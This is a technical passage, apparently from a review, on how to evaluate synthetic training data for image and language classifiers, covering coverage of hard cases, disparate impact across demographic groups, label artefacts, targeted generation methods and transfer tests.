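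Synthetic images can also be too easy. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* describes classifiers that recognise injuries after a disaster. The real data were 362 photographs of actors and medical manikins with simulated wounds. The researchers picked about 50 good images from each of several generators and used them to test classifiers trained on real photographs. Recall, the share of cases that a classifier detects, was 11% to 45% higher on the synthetic images than on matched real ones. Many of the synthetic images lacked the dirt, poor lighting and awkward camera angles found in the real photographs.

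Choosing the images by hand probably contributed to this difference, because people who look for clear, correctly labelled pictures tend to choose easy ones. But Adamkiewicz and colleagues did not select images by hand, and they also found that classifiers trained on real photographs recognised synthetic images fairly well, while those trained on synthetic images did poorly on real photographs. In the injury experiments, no generator consistently beat a much simpler method that makes new training images by distorting real photographs.

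Three checks can reveal whether the generator is missing the hard cases:

1. People inspect a random sample of the output for each request and count how many examples show what the developer asked for.
2. The evaluator calculates coverage separately for real hard examples and real ordinary ones. If synthetic data covers 80% of the ordinary examples and 20% of the hard ones, it is missing much of the hard subset.
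3. A model trained on real data labels the synthetic examples that are supposed to be hard. If it finds them much easier than real hard examples, they probably lack whatever makes the real ones difficult.

If the hard cases are missing, the evaluator should sample the generator many more times. A generator that produces a case once in 100 attempts can still supply it, but doing so takes a lot of compute. Tong and colleagues found that their mathematics generator could solve about 90% of a set of 500 competition problems with just over 100 attempts at each, and more than 99% with enough attempts. Earlier synthetic datasets therefore lacked hard solutions mostly because the generators made too few attempts. If a case still never appears, the developer needs a different generator or real examples.

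### Groups that the generator fits less well

A generator may produce examples of every group but imitate some groups poorly. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, define disparate impact by how much each group loses when synthetic data replaces real data. If *u* is a model's performance on a group's real test data, the loss for group *k* is

*L*(*k*) = *u*(real, *k*) − *u*(synthetic, *k*)

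There is no disparate impact if no two groups' losses differ by more than a tolerance the evaluator sets. Each group has its own real-data control, so a group that was already difficult does not count as evidence against the generator.

They tested several generators on nearly 490,000 American census records, which included about ten times as many white people as Black people. The generators learn which attributes depend on which others, then draw new records from those relationships. To measure mismatch, the researchers took every pair of attributes and compared how often each combination of values occurred in the real and synthetic records. A mismatch of 0 means identical frequencies, and 100 means no overlap. They also trained classifiers to predict income level and measured the loss in AUC, here on a scale of 0 to 100. For a generator called AIM, without added privacy protection, the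 results were:

| Group | Mismatch, one shared generator | Mismatch, one generator per group | AUC loss, shared | AUC loss, per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 3.17 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| White women | 3.48 | 1.72 | 1.08 | 1.18 |
| Black men | 12.03 | 2.98 | 1.34 | 1.41 |
| Black women | 11.21 | 3.16 | 1.48 | 0.82 |

The shared generator fitted the records of Black people three to four times worse than those of white people. Chance alone makes the mismatch somewhat larger for smaller groups. But the separate generators reduced it from 11 or 12 points to about 3, so chance can explain only a small part of the original mismatch.

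The differences in AUC loss were much smaller. With MST, the simplest generator, the mismatch was about 16 for Black people and 7 for white people, yet Black men and white men lost almost the same AUC (8.0 and 7.9 points). Women in both groups lost about 10. A generator can misrepresent attributes that hardly affect the prediction, so a poor fit suggests that the generator may have widened the gap but doesn't prove it.

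A model may fit a group poorly because the group is small or because its attributes are related in more complicated ways. Andrey and colleagues separated these explanations using artificial data with two groups. In one condition, they reduced one group's share from 50% to 10%. In another, they kept the groups equal in size but gave one a more complicated structure. A third condition combined both disadvantages.

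Every generator fitted the smaller group worse. The fit to the more complicated group was worst when the generator was too simple to represent that group's structure, and the effects of size and complexity added up. One version of AIM showed no consistent disparity when the groups differed only in complexity. But when the complicated group was also smaller, the disparity was larger than when the groups differed only in size, probably because the generator selected a structure that suited the majority.

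Training a separate generator for each group is therefore a useful test. If the small group's fit improves greatly, as in the table, the shared generator was fitting the majority better by fitting the small group worse. If the fit stays poor, the group may have too few real records, or the generator may be too simple for it. To distinguish these, the evaluator can also try a more flexible generator and train on a larger group cut to the same size.

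Privacy protection complicates the test because some generators add random noise to hide whether a particular person was in the data, and the same amount of noise distorts a small group more. With the strongest protection in the experiment, a separate MST generator fitted Black men no better than the shared one, and their AUC loss rose from 8.0 to 16.7 points. All these results come from categorical tables, and the causes may be harder to separate in text or image generators.

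Synthetic records for a small group must be checked against real records that the generator has not seen. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) examines methods that create new examples of a rare class by blending real ones. A common check is whether the real example closest to the new one belongs to the same class. But the closest example is often one of those used in the blend, so the check passes automatically. On one kind of clinical data, the error rate was near zero when the check used the original examples and near 80% when it used real examples that the researchers had held back.

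### Losses that come from the labels

Sometimes a model's answers score worse against the test's labels without actually being worse. The clearest evidence comes from standard image augmentation, which alters real photographs to make training images more varied. This is only an analogy for synthetic data, because augmentation doesn't involve a generator.

One common method crops each photograph to a random part, sometimes as little as 8% of it, and enlarges that part. This raises average accuracy on ImageNet, but earlier studies found that it lowered accuracy on some classes by up to 20%. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) rescored models trained this way, using labels that list every answer people judged correct. ImageNet's own labels give only one answer per photograph, even if the photograph shows several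 objects or fits two categories equally well.

| Effect of the strongest cropping | Original labels | Better labels |
|---|---|---|
| Classes that lost more than 4 points | 83 | 37 |
| Average loss in the 50 classes that the original labels showed as worst affected | 5 points | 1 point |

Accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 63% to 47% under the original labels as cropping became stronger. Under the better labels, the strongest cropping gave the best accuracy on that class. The model had mostly switched from one acceptable answer to another.

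Some classes still lost accuracy, but none lost more than 11 points. The exact counts are uncertain because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a loss of 4 points is two images. The researchers also measured each loss from the class's best score at any cropping strength, which makes losses look larger. Both problems affect both sets of labels, so they don't explain why the better labels reduced the losses so much.

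The remaining losses often came from confusion between related classes. If cropping a photograph labelled "car" leaves only a wheel, the model learns to call wheels cars, and accuracy on "wheel" falls. Kirichenko and colleagues raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5% by reducing augmentation for classes like "car", whose labels the model was giving to too many other images. Earlier researchers had tried reducing augmentation for the affected classes themselves, which did not work.

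Synthetic data could cause the same kind of confusion. If a generator asked for cars produces many close-ups of wheels, accuracy will fall on the "wheel" class, even though the synthetic wheel images are fine. To check for this, an evaluator can calculate how often the model mislabels images of each class as each other class, and compare these rates between the synthetic arm and the real-data control. The evaluator can then inspect the synthetic examples of whichever class the model has begun to predict too often, in this case "car".

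Testing for a labelling artefact requires no new training. The evaluator repeats the label audit used when choosing the hard subset, but allows more than one correct label where several are reasonable, and then rescores the saved predictions from every arm. If the synthetic arm's extra gap disappears, the original labels caused it. A labelling artefact is unlikely to explain the HANS results, because the grammar of each template determines the label. It is more plausible for hard subsets made up of items that earlier models got wrong.

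## Aiming synthetic data at the hard cases and checking that it worked

Developers can try to close a gap by generating more examples of the cases a model gets wrong, but the result depends heavily on how they generate them. In *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026) compared three generation methods on NICO++, a collection of photographs of 60 kinds of animal and object in six settings, such as grass, water and dim light. Each pairing of an object with a setting is a group. The largest group has 811 training images and some groups have none. Each method added about 229,000 synthetic images to bring every group up to 811.

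| Synthetic images added | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 35.0% (± 4.1) | 50.3 points |
| Plain prompts | 85.2% | 33.5% (± 1.1) | 51.7 points |
| Feedback guidance | 85.3% | 49.2% (± 1.0) | 36.1 points |
| DecoupleGen | 85.8% | 49.2% (± 0.7) | 36.6 points |

Overall accuracy barely differs between the four rows, so it is almost no help in telling which images helped. Worst-group accuracy falls slightly with plain prompts, but the fall is well within the baseline's margin and so is not evidence of harm. The plain-prompt arm is the best control for the other two because it has the same number of images and balance of groups. The scores without synthetic images come from an earlier benchmark by other researchers.

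Part of each gap is due to chance, as with any worst-group score. NICO++ has 360 groups with about 49 test images each, so a model with a true accuracy of 85% on every group would still score only about 70% on its worst one. Chance alone cannot explain a score of 35% or a difference of 14 points between methods.

One older method achieved more than half of the gain from the best synthetic images without a generator. It retrains only the classifier's last layer, on balanced samples of the real images, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 43.3% (± 2.7) and an overall accuracy of 85.2%.

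### Guiding the generator with the classifier's uncertainty

Feedback guidance comes from Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification*. They first train a classifier on the real images, then use it to steer a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps. At each step, the generator changes the image *x* in this direction:

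∇ log *p*(*x*) + γ ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*) + ω ∇ *H*(*x*)

The first term makes the image more realistic, and the second makes it look more like the requested class *y*. *H* is the entropy of the classifier's predicted probabilities, which is highest when the classifier assigns every class the same probability. The third term therefore favours images that the classifier is likely to find ambiguous. The developer sets γ and ω. A high γ produces typical, easy images, while a high ω produces unusual ones. If ω is too high, an image requested as a chameleon may no longer show one.

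Text prompts alone were also ambiguous. Given the prompt "sorrel", the generator drew the plant, but in the dataset the word refers to a horse. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues therefore gave the generator a real image of the class along with the prompt. This made the output too similar to the real image, so they applied dropout to the image's embedding, randomly setting some of its numbers to zero.

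They tested each addition on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have 1,280 training images and others only five. Rare classes are those with fewer than 20 training images. Coverage is again the share of real images with a synthetic image nearby.

| Method | Average accuracy | Rare classes | Gap | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | 59.5% | 50.7% | 8.8 points | 0.69 |
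| Text and real image | 60.0% | 49.5% | 10.5 points | 0.68 |
| The same with dropout | 60.2% | 54.8% | 5.4 points | 0.72 |
| The same, guided by entropy | 65.7% | 57.7% | 8.0 points | 0.61 |
| The same, guided by "hardness" | 57.7% | 56.6% | 1.1 points | 0.82 |

Adding entropy guidance raised both scores but widened the gap, because common classes gained more than rare ones. The hardness method, which favours images far from the centre of their class, had by far the smallest gap and the lowest average accuracy. Ranking these methods by gap would put the hardness method first, even though entropy guidance is more accurate both on average and on rare classes.

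Coverage was also a poor guide to classifier performance here, since the entropy-guided images had the lowest coverage but produced the best classifier. Low coverage can mean that a generator is missing hard cases, but coverage alone is not enough to choose between generation methods.

### Separating objects from their usual surroundings

Liang and colleagues' DecoupleGen edits which objects appear together in a real photograph. Skis, for example, usually appear with a person, and classifiers often fail to recognise skis without one. Erasing the person may leave the skis floating in the air, and generating skis from a text prompt may produce a picture that looks nothing like the rest of the dataset.

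DecoupleGen works in three steps:

1. It fine-tunes the generator on a single photograph. Masks mark which pixels belong to the object, its usual companion and the background, and the generator learns a new made-up word for each part.
2. It writes a prompt that combines a learned word with ordinary ones. To remove the person from a picture of a handbag, it asks for a handbag in front of the learned background. It can also ask for a dog in the person's place.
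3. A separate image-recognition model checks the result. DecoupleGen discards the picture if the handbag is missing or the person is still there.

For NICO++, the method instead kept the learned word for the animal or object and changed the setting. It skipped the third step because the generated images already looked plausible.

The full procedure was used on COCO-Stuff, a dataset of everyday scenes. The hard subset for each of 20 kinds of object contains images where it appears without its usual companion. Scores are average precision out of 100, averaged over the 20 kinds:

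| Training data | With usual companion | Without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 64.8 | 24.1 | 40.7 |
| Real images, reweighted | 59.9 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| Plus 18,000 from plain prompts | 64.9 | 23.9 | 41.0 |
| Plus 18,000 from feedback guidance | 65.0 | 25.6 | 39.5 |
| Plus 18,000 from DecoupleGen | 65.6 | 27.2 | 38.4 |
| Plus 96,000 from DecoupleGen | 66.4 | 29.5 | 36.9 |

Reweighting gives unusual images more influence during training. It narrowed the gap by 9.0 points, but 4.9 of those came from a lower score on objects in their usual context. The larger DecoupleGen set narrowed the gap by only 3.8 points, but it raised both scores and gave the best result on the hard subset.

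Checking that the edits had succeeded improved results on the hard subset. A model trained on 18,000 images that passed the check scored 27.2 there, compared with 25.7 for one trained on 18,000 images chosen at random from DecoupleGen's output.

The improvement looks much smaller on a "bias score", which compares the probability the classifier assigns to an object when its usual companion is present and when it is absent. The score improved for only 3 of 14 kinds of object and changed little for the rest, because the classifier had become better at recognising the objects in both situations. Liang and colleagues also found that the generator had introduced new pairings, such as wine glasses with dining tables. A developer who removes one shortcut should therefore count how often features occur together in the new data before training on it.

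### Generating and filtering sentence pairs

With text, a developer can generate many examples and keep those that do not support a known shortcut. Wu and colleagues did this for natural language inference with the z-statistic filter described earlier. Because it rejected most of what a generator trained on SNLI wrote, they also trained the generator to produce fewer biased pairs. The full method has five steps:

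1. Fine-tune GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, to write a premise, a label and a matching hypothesis.
2. Pair each real premise and hypothesis with a wrong label, and train the generator to make that hypothesis less likely under that label. This reduces labelling errors.
3. Run the filter on the original dataset. Train the generator further on the pairs that pass, and make the words that gave away the label in rejected pairs less likely.
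4. Generate a large number of pairs, and discard those whose labels a strong inference model finds improbable.
5. Run the filter on the remaining pairs and combine them with the original data.

They tried three versions of the last step. The first kept all the original data and added synthetic pairs without its most biased features. The second filtered the original and synthetic data separately and merged the results. The third filtered the original data first, then added only synthetic pairs that did not share the remaining biases. The table gives BERT's average accuracy over five runs, with SNLI-trained models in the first two columns of scores and MultiNLI-trained models in the last two:

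| Training data | SNLI | SNLI-hard | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.45% | 80.34% | 83.87% | 54.36% |
| Original kept, synthetic added | 90.67% | 81.78% | 84.72% | 62.57% |
| Both filtered separately | 88.11% | 82.81% | 82.48% | 65.11% |
| Original filtered first | 88.08% | 82.82% | 82.55% | 67.69% |

On SNLI, keeping the original data narrowed the gap by 1.2 points while raising both scores. Filtering the two sources separately narrowed it by 4.8 points, but only 2.5 of those points came from better accuracy on SNLI-hard. The other 2.3 came from a drop in overall accuracy.

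Accuracy on the ordinary items fell more than overall accuracy did, because SNLI-hard makes up about a third of the SNLI test set and accuracy on that third improved. Accuracy on the other two thirds must have dropped from about 95% to 91%. A model can solve these items from the hypothesis alone, so it had probably reached some of the lost correct answers without using the premise. A developer whose users send similar sentences would still notice the drop.

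The results on HANS are more favourable. When the original data was filtered first, HANS accuracy rose by 13.3 points (95% interval roughly 9 to 18), while MultiNLI accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. HANS accuracy was also 5 points higher than when the original data was kept, but variation between runs is too large to confirm that difference.

The experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from the filter and how much from the extra data. The enlarged training sets had roughly 70% to 110% more examples than the originals, and Wu and colleagues report no comparison with the same number of unfiltered synthetic pairs.

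Changing the training method achieved much the same result on SNLI without synthetic data. In a product of experts, a model that sees only the hypothesis contributes to every prediction during training, so the main model gains little from learning to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. With the original data, this method scored 90.25% on SNLI and 82.92% on SNLI-hard in a single run, matching the best synthetic datasets on the hard items with almost no loss in overall accuracy. Combining it with synthetic data raised SNLI-hard accuracy to 84.48% but lowered SNLI accuracy to 87.65%.

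### Starting from ambiguous examples

Filtering for known shortcuts requires someone to list them. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) instead used a model's behaviour during training to choose which examples to imitate. They trained RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI and looked for ambiguous examples, those where the model's confidence in the correct label varied most between passes over the data. Earlier research had found that training on such examples makes models more robust.

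For each ambiguous example, they found four others with the same label that the model represented similarly. The examples in a group often shared a kind of reasoning. In one group, the premise gave a percentage and the hypothesis gave the remainder. Given all five examples, GPT-3 wrote new ones with the same pattern, such as "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and "99 percent of the seats were occupied".

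The researchers removed copies and other obvious failures, then kept the half of the remaining pairs on which RoBERTa checkpoints disagreed most. Two crowdworkers labelled each pair and could revise or reject it. The finished dataset, WANLI, has 107,885 pairs, of which people revised only 3.5%. Human labels were essential because GPT-3 often failed to copy the pattern. The researchers balanced their requests across the three labels, but crowdworkers labelled only about 15% of the results as contradictions.

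Liu and colleagues then trained RoBERTa-large on different combinations of the two datasets. The MultiNLI scores, from the paper's appendix, are for the "matched" validation set:

| Training data | MultiNLI | HANS | Change in HANS | Change in MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 90.30% | 78.08% | – | – |
| MultiNLI with WANLI added | 89.90% | 82.00% | +3.92 | −0.40 |
| MultiNLI with part replaced by WANLI | 89.63% | 83.10% | +5.02 | −0.67 |
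| WANLI alone | 80.17% | 89.28% | +11.20 | −10.13 |

Training on WANLI alone gave the best HANS score but lost about as much on MultiNLI as it gained on HANS. Replacing part of MultiNLI with WANLI gave nearly half of the HANS gain with a small fraction of the loss on MultiNLI. It also did slightly better on HANS than adding WANLI to the full dataset, perhaps because the model had fewer MultiNLI pairs from which to learn the shortcut, but each figure appears to come from a single run.

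The drop on MultiNLI has at least two possible causes. The model may have lost clues that work only on MultiNLI, as Liu and colleagues suggest in arguing that MultiNLI is not a definitive measure of ability. Or the model may have learned to predict contradiction too rarely, because WANLI has far fewer examples with that label than MultiNLI. Measuring accuracy for each label on MultiNLI would help distinguish these explanations.

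A preference for "non-entailment" is unlikely to explain the gain on HANS, because entailment is slightly more common in WANLI's training data than in MultiNLI's (37% compared with a third). Dataset size does not explain it either. The researchers trained models on two subsets of MultiNLI as large as WANLI, one chosen at random and one made up of the most ambiguous examples, and models trained on WANLI did better on every test. Training on WANLI also raised HANS accuracy by about 10 points for T5, a model the researchers had not used to choose the examples.

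These controls do not show which part of the process mattered. WANLI differs from MultiNLI in its new human labels, its GPT-3 sentences and its choice of ambiguous examples, and the researchers could not afford to build separate datasets that left out each one in turn. WANLI also has its own shortcuts, such as the words "second" and "was", which correlate with particular labels for no obvious reason. But a classifier that saw only the hypothesis was less accurate on WANLI (41.6%) than on an equally large sample of MultiNLI (49.6%).

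### Balancing groups in medical images and photographs

Developers who know which groups are rare can request more synthetic examples of each group by naming it. For the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, Moroianu and colleagues took the findings from each real radiology report and requested a synthetic image for every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic categories. Other models then estimated the patient's sex, race and age from each image, and the researchers discarded a request if its images repeatedly failed this check.

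The check removed 9.4% of the requests, nearly all of them for images of Asian patients. The researchers made about 156,000 requests for each racial or ethnic category and ended with around 155,700 images each for Black, Hispanic and white patients, but only 97,903 for Asian patients. About 37% of the requests for Asian patients failed, compared with less than 0.2% for every other category. Asian patients had also supplied the fewest real images for training the generator, at 2,452. The failures could come from the generator, the model that checked race, or both.

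Training first on these images and then on real ones improved AUC for most groups. At the hospital that supplied the real data, it helped seven of the eight groups defined by sex and race. The exception was Asian women, even though Asian patients had the largest relative increase in images, about fortyfold. The AUC gap between the best and worst of the eight groups stayed at 0.149 at that hospital but fell from 0.051 to 0.038 on images from another hospital.

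Moroianu and colleagues did not compare balanced synthetic images with an equal number of synthetic images in the original proportions. The improvement could therefore come mostly from pretraining on many X-rays rather than from balancing them. Adding an unbalanced synthetic arm would test this, much as the plain-prompt arm did for NICO++.

Balanced images are most useful when real examples of a group are almost absent. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* describes tests on three datasets, first with their usual imbalance and then with a version in which 99.9% of the training images followed the shortcut. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the rare group is blond men. The synthetic method first trains a classifier on equal numbers of generated images from each group, then retrains only its last layer on real ones. Group-DRO, the main alternative,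 uses only real images and minimises the error of whichever group is currently worst. The scores are worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group-DRO | Balanced synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual imbalance | 63.7% | 91.4% | 88.1% |
| Waterbirds, 99.9% biased | 29.0% | 23.5% | 84.2% |
| CelebA, usual imbalance | 47.8% | 88.9% | 84.1% |
| CelebA, 99.9% biased | 31.7% | 27.2% | 81.8% |
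| UTKFace, usual imbalance | 74.3% | 81.6% | 76.0% |
| UTKFace, 99.9% biased | 31.0% | 30.5% | 60.5% |

With the usual imbalance, Group-DRO did better than training with synthetic images on all three datasets, and it needed no generator. Under extreme bias, there were too few real examples of the rare groups for Group-DRO to learn from, and training with synthetic images did much better. The generator had been pretrained on many images of people and birds, so its output could add information that the biased dataset lacked. To make images of blond men, for example, the researchers fine-tuned a generator on blond women and then prompted it for men.

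This approach worked less well on UTKFace, where the missing groups were girls and adult men. Many of the generated faces were irrelevant or looked unlike those in the dataset, and a generator with no fine-tuning gave better worst-group accuracy (67.8%). On the usual version of UTKFace, most synthetic methods did worse than ordinary training. A developer with a reasonable number of real hard examples should therefore try reweighting or Group-DRO before using a generator.

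### A targeted experiment that found no benefit

Targeting can fail even when it changes the training data in the intended way. Dobhal and Singh tested whether a model that outlines camouflaged animals would learn more from synthetic images aimed at its weaknesses. Every arm started with the same 4,447 synthetic images. The main arms then added 1,000 more from the same generator and differed only in how the researchers chose those additional images.

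The targeting method divided 4,040 unlabelled real photographs into 75 clusters of similar images. It then measured the model's uncertainty on each cluster by comparing the model's outlines with those produced by a running average of its earlier versions. Clusters where the two sets of outlines differed more received a larger share of the 1,000 synthetic images.

Random selection is an incomplete control for this method because targeting both changes which clusters receive images and concentrates the images in fewer clusters, and either change could affect the result. Dobhal and Singh therefore added three arms that were exactly as concentrated as the targeted one. One shuffled the uncertainty scores among the clusters, one reversed them so that the easiest clusters received the most images, and one used the model's true errors on the test set, which no developer could know in practice.

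They scored the outlines from 0 to 1 with a measure that rewards getting an animal's shape right. Most models scored around 0.70. As described earlier, their threshold for a real difference was twice the standard deviation between runs:

| Comparison | Runs per arm | Difference | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted and random | 8 | +0.0024 | 0.0069 |
| Targeted by true errors, and random | 3 | +0.0008 | 0.0061 |
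| Targeted and random, with more training steps | 3 | +0.0014 | 0.0116 |
| Targeted, and a simpler training method | 3 | +0.0197 | 0.0060 |

The first three comparisons found no detectable benefit. The second also shows that a better estimate of uncertainty would probably not have helped. The model's uncertainty correlated only weakly (0.24) with its true errors, yet replacing it with the true errors made no detectable difference. With eight runs per arm, the reversed selection had a slightly higher average than the targeted one, but that difference was also within the noise.

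The last comparison was a positive control. It shows that the experiment could detect a difference of about 0.02, but not one a tenth that size. The 95% interval for the main difference runs from −0.0020 to +0.0067, so a small benefit remains possible. The interval excludes an improvement of 0.0142, the effect size the researchers had reproduced for an earlier method and wanted to be able to detect.

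Concentration may have had a small effect of its own. When the researchers later scored how accurately one of their two models traced the animals' edges, the targeted and reversed selections both beat the random one by similar amounts. Comparing only the targeted and random selections would have made this improvement look like an effect of targeting. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the second model did not show the effect, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

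Dobhal and Singh found several reasons why targeting could not do much here:

- The photographs did not form distinct clusters, and only about a fifth of the variation in error lay between them. Choosing the right clusters could not address the rest.
- The photographs came from two collections. More than half of the targeted images went to clusters of photographs from the smaller one, while the main test used images like those in the larger one.
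- The generator painted new backgrounds behind existing animals and never produced a new animal. Its images covered only 13% to 54% of the variety in the real photographs.
- The 1,000 added images made up 18% of the training set, and any two selections shared about half of them. The arms therefore differed in only about 9% of their training images.

A developer can check all four before training. The study measured average performance on whole test sets, not on a separate hard subset, so it does not show whether targeting changed the gap. An evaluator could rescore the saved predictions on a fixed set of the hardest animals, as long as the set was chosen using other models.

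The result is also consistent with the success of feedback guidance on NICO++, because feedback guidance changed the images being generated, whereas this method selected from existing ones. Similarly, extra attempts at difficult math problems helped because they produced correct solutions missing from the earlier training sets.

### Checking for teaching to the test

A model can do well on a hard subset because it has learned the format of the questions. This is a particular risk when a developer writes synthetic examples to resemble that subset. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested the most direct form of this in 2019 by adding 30,000 pairs to MultiNLI's training data. The pairs were built from the same 30 templates as HANS, but none appeared in HANS itself. Most of their models, including BERT, then scored very well on HANS.

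That result may mean that BERT learned to pay attention to grammar when two sentences share all their words, or that it memorised the correct label for each template. Keeping the test items out of the training data cannot distinguish these explanations, because those items still follow templates that BERT saw in training.

McCoy and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. In the first, they left some templates out of the added data and tested BERT on those. It did well on some of them, so it had learned more than a list of templates. In the second, they used a test that other researchers had built around comparisons, such as "The cat is calmer than the dog" and "The dog is calmer than the cat". HANS contains no comparisons, but a model that relies on word overlap gets such pairs wrong too. Training on HANS-like pairs helped BERT greatly on the test's short sentences and modestly on its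 long ones.

Anyone who generates targeted data can use the same design:

1. Divide the hard subset by template or construction, and choose some to withhold. Neither the generator's prompts nor its training data should include them.
2. Generate training data for the other constructions, with examples where the heuristic succeeds as well as examples where it fails.
3. Score the trained and withheld constructions separately, and include withheld examples where the heuristic gives the right answer.
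4. Score a second hard subset that tests the same weakness with different vocabulary and sentence structures.
5. Repeat with different constructions withheld, because some may be much easier to transfer to than others.

These invented scores show three possible outcomes for a model that starts with a strong overlap heuristic:

| Model | Trained templates, heuristic fails | Withheld templates, heuristic fails | Second hard subset | Withheld templates, heuristic succeeds |
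|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7% | 7% | 15% | 97% |
| Memorised the templates | 99% | 9% | 16% | 97% |
| Learned to use grammar | 99% | 80% | 65% | 94% |
| Reversed the heuristic | 99% | 95% | 90% | 15% |

All three trained models score the same on their training templates. The last one scores best on both transfer tests, but it has only learned to answer "non-entailment" whenever the words overlap. The final column shows this failure, unless the second step has already prevented it.

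In the *WANLI* experiments, a large gain on one hard test transferred unevenly to others. Liu and colleagues added the training examples from ANLI, which people wrote to fool particular models, to MultiNLI. Accuracy on the ANLI test rose from 32.4% to 53.8%. Accuracy on HANS stayed at about 78%, and on a set that experts wrote to test many aspects of language it fell from 68.5% to 66.8%, although some other tests improved. Training on WANLI alone raised ANLI accuracy less, to 41.1%, but it beat training on MultiNLI alone on all seven of the other outside tests. None of these test sets supplied examples for WANLI, so the results are good evidence of transfer.

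The filtered data from Wu and colleagues transferred more selectively. Their filter targeted word overlap and clues in the hypothesis. The version that began by filtering the original data raised the average score on a collection of tests for different weaknesses from 71.2% to 75.4%, but scores on a group of stress tests hardly changed (69.2% to 69.3%). That version seems to have helped with the weaknesses it targeted and some related ones without making BERT more robust in general.

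Images allow a similar check. In the NICO++ experiments, the prompts named the same six settings that defined the test groups, so the results do not show whether the classifier would recognise a dog in a seventh setting. An evaluator could withhold one setting from all the prompts and score the classifier on it separately. Liang and colleagues ran a related test on COCO-Stuff, where DecoupleGen removed only each object's most misleading companion. The bias score for the second most misleading companion improved for 9 of 13 kinds of object and stayed about the same for the rest, which suggests that the benefit extended beyond the targeted pairing.

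Transfer tests are informative only if the second hard subset is new to the model. Dobhal and Singh found that 50 of the 76 images in CHAMELEON, a standard test of camouflaged-animal detection, were copies of images in two common training collections. A search for identical files found none of them, because the copies were in a different file format and some were also resized or cropped. They found the copies by comparing the pictures themselves. The copied images did not seem unusually easy for the models, but that was clear only after the comparison. The overlap check for the main hard subset should therefore also cover the second one, and for images it should look for altered copies.
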